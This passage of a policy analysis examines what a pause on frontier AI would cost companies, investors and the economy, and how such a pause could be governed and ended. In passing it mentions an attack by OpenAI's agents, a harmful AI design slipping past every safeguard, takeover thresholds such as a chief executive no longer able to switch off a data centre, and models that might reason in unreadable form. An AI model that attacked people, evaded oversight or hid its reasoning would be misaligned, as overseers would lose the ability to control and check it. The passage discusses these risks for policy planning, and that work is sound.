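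A year earlier, the same halt would still have left the company with a loss. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and $9.7 billion in expenses, including $4.1 billion for research compute. Without the research compute, it would have lost $1.1 billion.

A ban on large training runs alone would save companies less. At the three companies for which Epoch AI has made the comparison, final training runs use less than half of research compute, and experiments and other development work use the rest. Companies would also keep paying salaries unless they dismissed researchers they would want back.

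Revenue is harder to predict than costs. Customers pay for most of Anthropic's services by use, and many can leave with little or no notice. The company credits its growth to new models and products, which a pause would stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. If he is right, a company that paused alone could lose customers within months, a danger that a rule binding every company would remove.

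### Cheaper AI for customers

If a quarter of the chips served customers before the halt and all of them did afterwards, companies would have four times as much computing to sell. The price would have to fall until people bought it. Economists measure their response by the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If ε is constant,

new price = old price × 4^(−1/ε)

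new revenue = old revenue × 4^(1 − 1/ε)

| Elasticity (assumed) | Fall in price | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | A quarter |
| 1 | 75% | The same |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 50% | Twice |

Demand for AI has grown so fast that an elasticity above 1 is plausible, at least at first. Companies could also leave chips idle to keep prices up, but each would gain by selling more while its rivals held back. The AI Futures Project's rule that all compute must go to outside customers would forbid them to leave chips idle.

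A long halt would also make the companies' products more alike, because followers would catch up with the leaders. Customers would then choose mainly on price. Companies already compete on price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Customers would therefore gain from a halt in the short run, partly at the companies' expense, but would have to wait for better models.

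### $895 billion in commitments

The contracts are the largest obstacle. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) sets out when the payments fall due:

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
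| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | $30 billion |

Some of these contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the chips. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be $67.8 billion a year, which is $2 billion less than the payments due in the first year, before salaries. It could cover the gap with the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But if revenue stayed flat, it would be short by about $48 billion a year from October 2027, again before salaries. Anthropic could afford a one-year halt fairly easily, but a halt of several years would force it to find many more customers, renegotiate or default.

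Anthropic could avoid some of the payments. About $213.8 billion is in contracts that it can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Its May agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month allowed either side to leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But contracts without a fixed price could add $150–175 billion to the total.

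### Suppliers, lenders and shareholders

When Anthropic avoids a payment, a supplier loses that income. Broadcom, which helps make AI chips, may provide up to $42 billion of financing for Anthropic's own data centres, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Epoch AI explains that banks, insurers and other institutions lend the money up front, while Broadcom and Google take on part of the risk that Anthropic will not pay. Google would therefore bear part of the loss if Anthropic defaulted. It also competes with Anthropic, owns part of it, rents it chips and buys its models.

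Chip makers would probably lose less from a pause than readers of headlines about frontier companies might expect. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute goes to uses other than frontier AI, and the buyers of that compute could order more chips during a pause. They might not want to if frontier companies were selling off spare capacity at the same time.

Shareholders have the most to lose because they have paid for growth. MarketWatch put the value that Anthropic was seeking at $1.5–2 trillion, and the lower figure is 22 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If a long halt led investors to value the company at an illustrative eight times revenue, it would be worth about $540 billion, 64% less than that lower figure. An analyst at PitchBook, a financial data firm, would cut his valuation by only 11%, from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion, if Anthropic spent more than $600 billion on AI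 resources before 2031 and revenue did not keep up. But his scenario assumes that the company is still free to train better models. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to automate AI research, an activity that a pause would stop.

### The effect on growth

If a pause led companies to buy fewer servers, the American economy would lose much less than AI's apparent share of growth suggests. People who argue that a pause would be ruinous can cite Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, who calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. But that category includes more than AI, and much of the equipment is imported. A server made in Taiwan adds to American investment, but it also adds to imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate the country's output.

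Economists have hardly tried to estimate what a pause would cost the economy. Houlden's calculation for a six-month pause measures the value of the whole future rather than next year's output or jobs. Houlden also assumes that a pause would delay the growth that AI brings, but businesses would still be learning to use existing models during the pause, as they do with any new technology.

Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Goldman Sachs expects it to total about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, which R&D World compares to almost a quarter of annual American output. A halt would lower American output by roughly $100 billion, or 0.3%, if $600 billion of the current trillion is American, the halt cuts that by a third, and half of the lost purchases would have been imports. All three shares are assumptions.

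Falling share prices could do more harm. If AI shares lost $5 trillion and households spent three cents less for each dollar of lost wealth, spending would fall by $150 billion, or another 0.5% of output. Together these losses would mean a bad year for the economy but not a depression, unless lenders also failed.

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in November 2026, although AI development had not paused. Weak results from Intel and Amazon had added to worries about AI spending at the end of October. The falls show how quickly investors sell when they doubt that the spending will pay off, and a sudden halt would give them a far stronger reason to sell. They would probably start as soon as a pause looked likely, so a government could face the financial damage while it was still drafting the rule. The falls are weaker evidence of how large that damage would be, because investors had several worries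 at once.

### Money, polls and votes

Opponents of strict AI rules organised earlier than supporters, and with more money. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections, started in August 2025 and reported raising $125 million that year. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The committee wanted light national rules in place of state laws. Meta set up separate groups for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

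These groups formed over who should regulate AI and how strictly, not over a pause. Donors can change their positions, as Brockman did when he and Altman called for limits in November. The investors who gave alongside him have not called for limits.

Opinion polls favour caution, but the level of support depends on the wording. In spring 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it. YouGov found 58–61% support with other wordings. Two years later Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing it as fast as possible with fewer such rules. 80% chose the first option and 9% the second, but someone who supports regulation could choose the first and still oppose any halt. The Future of Life Institute asked about prohibiting superintelligence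 until scientists agree that it is safe, which few people would oppose in the abstract. None of these polls tested whether people would accept a fall in their pension savings or a Chinese lead in AI.

The Democrats, who had pressed harder for action on AI, won Congress in the November midterms. In September, House Democrats had met privately to discuss AI, Sanders had arranged a briefing for senators, and Barack Obama had urged prospective presidential candidates to develop a "very clear plan". The Democrats' victory is poor evidence that voters want a pause, because voters weigh many issues in a midterm election.

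President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and Mike Johnson, then Speaker of the House, mostly deferred to the White House. Some Republicans broke with the president. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack by OpenAI's agents, and Steve Bannon appeared on the same conference programme as Sanders.

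Congress is also slow even when both parties agree. A bipartisan group of senators recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" asked Rick Scott, a Republican senator, after listing Congress's other failures. Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". Congress moved quickly in the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020. A serious AI accident might have the same effect, but Congress would have little time to plan for the costs if it wrote a law within weeks.

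Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated countries grow faster.

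### Do the leading companies want to keep rivals out?

On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits within hours of one another. Amodei and the founders of OpenAI published the proposals described earlier, and Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. In their 2 December column, VandeHei and Allen described the companies as begging to be stopped. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

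David Sacks replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A hypothetical compliance cost of $100 million a year would take 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but all the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million a year.

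But Amodei's proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, so a firm that adapts a small model for hospitals would not pay these costs. Safety advocates instead answer Sacks by pointing out that small models carry risks too, especially when people can download them and remove the safeguards. That answer supports his argument, because a law that covered small models would impose the costs he describes.

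On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, accuse the companies of forming a cartel and suggest that they may want a slowdown because they are spending so much. Wimbish and Dayen would rather use existing laws. Anthropic's accounts give some support to the suggestion about spending, since dropping short-term compute would have turned its third-quarter loss into a profit. But Anthropic also needs fast growth to meet its commitments after 2027, and a long pause would put that growth at risk. A short, shared slowdown would suit its finances much better than a halt of several years, and Amodei has asked for something closer to the short slowdown.

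Whether a rule protects the leaders depends mostly on its design:

| Rule | Likely winners | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and audits for every AI developer | Large companies | The cost is much the same for a small firm |
| The same duties for frontier companies only | Smaller companies | They avoid the cost until they near the frontier |
| A ban on training above a fixed FLOP limit, with existing models still on sale | Companies that already have a model above the limit | Newcomers may not train an equal |
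| A ceiling on capability at the leaders' level | Followers | They may catch up while the leaders wait |
| A fixed percentage of compute for research | Nobody in particular | The ranking by research compute stays the same |
| Compulsory publication of research | Followers | They get the leaders' findings free |
| An antitrust exemption for a few named companies | Those companies | They may coordinate and outsiders may not |

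MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would protect existing companies more than anything Amodei has proposed would. MIRI has no products to protect, but a rule can benefit incumbents even if its drafters didn't intend it to. A regulator could reduce this advantage by making owners of models above the limit sell access to competitors at a regulated price. It could also let newcomers train models up to the level of the best one already on sale, but it would then have to monitor more companies near the frontier.

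A company's warning can also be true when the company stands to profit from it. DuPont stood to profit from a ban on CFCs, which were in fact damaging the ozone layer. Sacks's charge is a good reason to let independent experts write the thresholds and to refuse a private exemption from competition law. But many researchers with no shares in these companies also describe the danger, so the charge is a poor reason to dismiss it.

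### Making a halt cheaper

Letting companies keep selling existing models during a pause would probably save them more than any other measure, and it would cost taxpayers nothing. The pause would still cost companies money because the price of those models would fall. Any danger from the models in use would also remain.

Advance notice of a pause helps companies let short contracts run out. Ninety days would have been enough to leave the May agreement with SpaceX. But in Gan's scenario, 90 days' notice at the wrong moment would cover the most dangerous part of the run-up. Companies might also rush to finish large training runs before the deadline. Governments could avoid this by passing a law years ahead that states what would trigger a halt. Companies could then add a clause to each new contract that suspends take-or-pay charges during a government-ordered halt. Suppliers would charge more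 in return, and lenders would charge for the risk of a pause before one happened.

A phase-in could start by forbidding training runs larger than any so far, which would leave no existing chips idle. The share of compute allowed for research could then fall in steps as companies found customers for the rest. This would be easier on lenders than a sudden stop, but companies would make months of further progress at each step. A phase-in therefore suits a pause that begins early better than one that responds to a model that has already done something dangerous.

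If companies cannot leave their contracts, the government could compensate them for chips they can neither use nor resell. If three quarters of the payments due in the first year are for research, Anthropic's bill for a one-year halt would be at most $52 billion, and much less if customers took most of the capacity. The government could also rent the spare chips for safety research or for science that does not improve AI models. A levy on sales of AI services could cover part of these costs, since customers would be paying lower prices.

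Any promise of compensation would need a cut-off date, or companies would have a reason to sign more contracts just before a pause. The government should also limit compensation to money already committed. Paying shareholders for the profits they had hoped to make from stronger models could cost close to a trillion dollars for Anthropic alone, based on the valuations above. Investors also bought those shares after the company had warned them that its technology might be catastrophic.

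## How a pause would end

Anthropic owes its suppliers about $70 billion in the year to September 2027, so its managers and lenders would want to know from the first day of a pause when it could train again. The Chinese government would want to know too. Most proposals are vague about this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, suggests that the question of what to do during a long moratorium "can mostly be pushed to the future".

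The way a pause ends should be settled before it starts, even though the research plan has to stay open because nobody can know in advance what the research will find. During the pause, chips would accumulate and companies would develop a stake in when it ended. A company that had caught up would want to resume at once, while one whose old model still led the market might prefer to wait. Governments can agree more easily on who will judge when to end the pause before anyone knows whom the judges will favour.

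### Who would declare it over

| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | If the judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Lawmakers, in advance | None | The pause ends anyway, unless lawmakers extend it |
| Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | Expert opinion, and polls or votes | The pause continues |
| Safety case | A regulator, with outside assessors | Tests, company records and a written argument | The regulator averages their estimates |
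| Staged restart in Plan A | National governments | Published research and inspections | Leaders bargain |

A fixed end date is the only rule lenders can plan around. But it ends the pause whether or not researchers have learned anything, and companies could spend the last few weeks preparing data and code for the largest training run they could start as soon as it ends.

The 2025 statement on superintelligence has the opposite weakness. As quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the prohibition is "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in, but the statement does not specify who would measure either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. If "consensus" required most researchers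 to put the risk below 10%, that survey would have met the condition before any pause began. If it required nine in ten, the pause could last for decades. The campaign group PauseAI accepts that possibility, saying that alignment may be unsolvable and that in that case nobody should ever train such systems.

A safety case would require a company to persuade a regulator that its next training run was safe enough. The regulator could use the outside assessors that the AI Futures Project proposes for its risk ceiling. Suppose three assessors put the monthly risk of resuming at 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%, and the limit is 1%. If their estimates count equally, the average is 1.9% and the pause continues. If the government gives the highest estimate a tenth of the weight and splits the rest equally between the other two, the average is 0.8% and training resumes.

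The assessors would also have to agree on what they were predicting. The AI Futures Project notes that "takeover" could mean the day a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or the day a billion people are dead. It prefers early signs like the first, because governments may be powerless by the time of the second. A restart is especially hard to assess because the model to be trained doesn't exist yet. Assessors can test its predecessors, but otherwise they have to judge the company's plans, such as what staff would do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected.

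Plan A would restart in stages:

1. Every country declares its compute and stops new training.
2. After long negotiations, companies resume training in monitored data centres and publish their research. A ceiling limits how capable models may be, and the United States and China raise it together.
3. In the mid-2030s companies stop at the level of top human experts. They keep these models in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment.
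4. Once people are confident that the models are aligned, governments give them final control over things like nuclear weapons, while humans go on making policy. Superintelligence comes after that.

The plan's 2040 date for the fourth stage is a guess, not a deadline. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, write that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Astral Codex Ten proposes waiting until 2100 for superintelligence if the aligned models advise it.

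### The first training run afterwards

Most versions of a pause would leave chip factories running, so companies would have much more compute at the end than at the start. This increase is called the compute overhang. If usable compute doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) during a pause of m months.

| Length of pause | Compute doubles every nine months | Compute doubles every six months |
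|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 24 months | 6.3 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | About 100 times | About 1,000 times |

Suppose a company's largest run before a 24-month pause took 90 days and 10²⁷ FLOP (invented figures). With 16 times the compute after the pause, it could repeat that run in under six days, or spend 90 days on a run of 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the slower growth rate, it could repeat the run in two weeks or do one 6.3 times as large. If algorithms had also become three times as efficient each year, a run with 16 times the compute would match one with 144 times the compute using the old algorithms. Without the pause, the company would have trained several models along the way and could have found their faults one at a time.

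The overhang also cancels part of the delay. In Gan's scenario, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so 16 times the compute makes research four times as fast. If a 24-month pause comes at the start, Gan's formula gives a run-up of 6.5 months afterwards instead of 18. The two-year pause would therefore delay the end of the run-up by only about a year. The second half of the capability range, where most of the danger lies, would take six weeks instead of three months.

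### The argument that a pause backfires

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would do more harm than good, partly for this reason. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the worry, companies would make one giant jump instead of progressing gradually, and people would lose the chance to debug fairly simple systems along the way. Belrose expected politics to make the jump worse, because lifting the pause would become "a highly politicized culture war issue" with little connection to the state of safety research. She expected pressure to lift it all at once to grow as countries outside the pause caught up. She also predicted that the least careful researchers would go to work for laboratories in those countries, some of them remotely, and that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model.

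The predictions about other countries apply much less strongly to a pause that includes both the United States and China. Loopholes, politics and the overhang would still be problems, but the overhang would be small after a short pause. At these growth rates, companies' compute would at most have doubled during the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for. Companies that couldn't train models might also order fewer chips.

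Gan finds that faster progress after a pause can even reduce the danger. The earlier calculation, in which a pause slightly raises the risk if safety research achieves nothing, held compute fixed. When compute grows, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company later spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance. These results assume that the danger of advancing depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. Belrose's side would reject that assumption, and it is hard to accept when a company has only six weeks to notice a fault.

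A co-author of Plan A also thinks a badly run pause can leave the world worse off, by using up political will and the lead over rivals while chips accumulate. Yet *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by the same co-author, puts the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with ten years of crude limits on compute, and 95% if governments carry out Plan A well. These are personal guesses, but they imply that even a crude pause is better on average than no pause.

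### Limiting the jump

Governments could limit chip production as well as training. Plan A would instead let chip production grow, arguing that extra compute can make AI safer. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can check. A more efficient design might reason in numbers that nobody can read, but companies with plenty of chips can keep using the less efficient, readable design.

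*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies very fast AI progress, estimates that compute under the plan would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI research about five times as fast. At that rate, a burst that would have taken a year without the added compute would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's rule, in which speed grows with the square root of compute, it would still take only five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also start using every published algorithm that regulators had banned.

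Plan A's threat to destroy a cheat's new data centres would be easy to carry out, because the United States would build its own in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that either government would do so. Fear of retaliation, which keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, would here protect the cheat, since a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own. The plan also lets each country keep some older chips in reserve, in the proportions that held before the deal, so if China carried out the threat and lost its new data centres in return, its compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

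Forethought leans towards starting with few chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, though it is unsure which path is safer. Its best argument is that governments can add chips later if that turns out to be safer, but would find it very hard to destroy factories and data centres once the economy depended on them. Starting with few chips seems better if a deal might not last.

Where the chips already exist, regulators can lift a pause in steps. Suppose that after a 24-month pause they let the largest permitted training run double every three months, starting from its pre-pause size. If the compute companies could use for a single run doubles every nine months, including during the pause, the limit catches up after 12 months. If it doubles every six months, catching up takes 24 months. Companies will press for bigger steps, so the original law should set the schedule.

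Regulators could also hold research to its pre-pause speed. In Gan's scenario, companies could follow the original path with an eighth of their compute after a one-year pause, instead of the usual half, and with about 3% after a two-year pause. They could make the overhang useful by using the rest for safety research or customers.

In one version, a company spends a year entirely on safety research, then resumes at the old pace and puts all its spare compute into safety. At Gan's assumed rate of learning, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, which no company with Anthropic's commitments could survive without help. In a version that takes less from customers, safety research gets all the compute for 7.5 months. After that, 21% of compute goes to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. The chance of catastrophe is then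 8%, and customers lose about half the value of the first two years' service, but only 4% of the value over five years.

### Ending too soon, or never

A co-author of Plan A puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. At a constant rate, that is 6.7% a year. A pause would then have an 87% chance of lasting two years, 71% for five, and 12.5% for the thirty that Yudkowsky thinks alignment may need. The constant rate is a simplification, since an election or a recession could concentrate much of the risk in a single year. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for about three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026.

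*AI 2040 Plan A* favors its pause over the longer stop in Plan S mainly because of the risk of collapse. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes it as preferring that the race restart "sooner under good conditions" than later in chaos. But if half of all deals fail within ten years, Plan A's five-year pause is at risk too. This is a reason to use the first years well and to leave as little spare compute as possible for whoever restarts the race.

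Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that a pause might never end. He pointed out that supposedly temporary moratoria on above-ground nuclear tests and some genetic engineering became permanent, and that strict rules nearly stopped nuclear plant construction for decades. He expected an indefinite pause on AI either to collapse, releasing the whole overhang, or to need ever harsher international pressure. David Manheim replied that he did not expect a policy to survive once people agreed it was irrelevant. His reply offers some reassurance if a pause's supporters would admit that the danger had passed, but a regulator who fears blame for a disaster may never admit it.

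Stagnation would bring dangers as well as slower growth. Astral Codex Ten put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance of extinction or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50%, mainly because of engineered diseases and failing institutions. Nobody can measure either probability, and the second includes outcomes much milder than extinction. The comparison still shows why someone who takes AI risk seriously may support a pause of a few years but oppose a permanent one.

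A pause could also end for only one group. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the question of when it would be safe to exempt a single secure, monitored project, and envisions an international one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven safety features for an American version under direct government control. If everyone else still had to wait, whoever ran such a project would have a monopoly on the strongest AI. Such an exception needs much wider consent than continuing a pause does, and PauseAI would allow superintelligence only under strong democratic control.

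One of Plan A's authors argues that the plan would at least spread power better than the alternatives, because more companies in more countries would have frontier AI. A commenter replied that any plan that spreads power widely could be changed slightly to leave it with the governments and companies in charge, and that they would prefer that version. For example, they could keep Plan A's inspections but drop its promise not to store people's conversations with AI. Preserving that promise would require a law that outsiders could enforce in court.

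### Who settles a disagreement

Plan A describes inspections in great detail but not how the two governments would make decisions. In its scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators approve of the method, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that international agreements exist to replace such contests with rules, and cites the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure as an example. Friedman also asks who would set the capability thresholds and how countries would share the gains after a slowdown.

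One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He or she added that muddling through with open research would still be better than no deal. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself keep countries from signing. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to a panel of experts who often disagree.

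The critic is right that few governments would expose their economies to a rival on these terms. Still, written procedures cannot bind a great power that no longer wants to follow them. The United States, for example, disabled the WTO's appeals body in 2019 by blocking new judges. The most useful thing to settle in advance is what happens while the two sides disagree. If both must approve every rise in the ceiling, either can block increases indefinitely or demand something unrelated in return. A better default might be a small, scheduled rise that goes ahead unless one side publishes specific evidence of danger, in which case the two sides would hold a joint review with a deadline. MIRI's draft has a temporary default of this kind for tightening its training threshold.

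Even a good procedure can fail if officials explain warnings away. The greatest concern in Plan A is a harmful design that gets past every safeguard. In several of its hypothetical failures, the inspections work, but regulators defer to the companies, or leaders approve a weak safety case because they want their own project to succeed.

Adding assessors helps, but the voting rule can make a pause more likely to let dangerous runs through or to block safe ones. Suppose five assessors each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong. If a majority is enough to restart, they would approve a dangerous run 6% of the time and a safe one 94% of the time. If all five must agree, they would almost never approve a dangerous run, but they would also refuse about two-thirds of safe ones. If all five relied on the same misleading test, neither rule would help much.

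Four features would make both failures less likely:

- **Terms of office.** Judges who serve for longer than a president, with one replaced every year or two, are harder to pack. They also need protection from dismissal, since President Trump removed two FTC commissioners in 2025 before their terms were up.
- **Published reasons.** Before a test, officials should write down which result would stop the restart. Afterwards they should publish the result, their decision and any dissent. They could still ignore a warning, but other people would see them do it.
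- **Appeal in both directions.** A company can normally challenge a refusal in court, but nobody has the same reason to challenge an approval. A dissenting assessor should be able to suspend an approval for, say, thirty days while a second panel looks at it.
- **Automatic expiry.** Lawmakers should have to renew a pause every year or two, so that it cannot continue through neglect. If they fail to renew it, the scheduled steps should begin, because an abrupt end would release the whole overhang at once.
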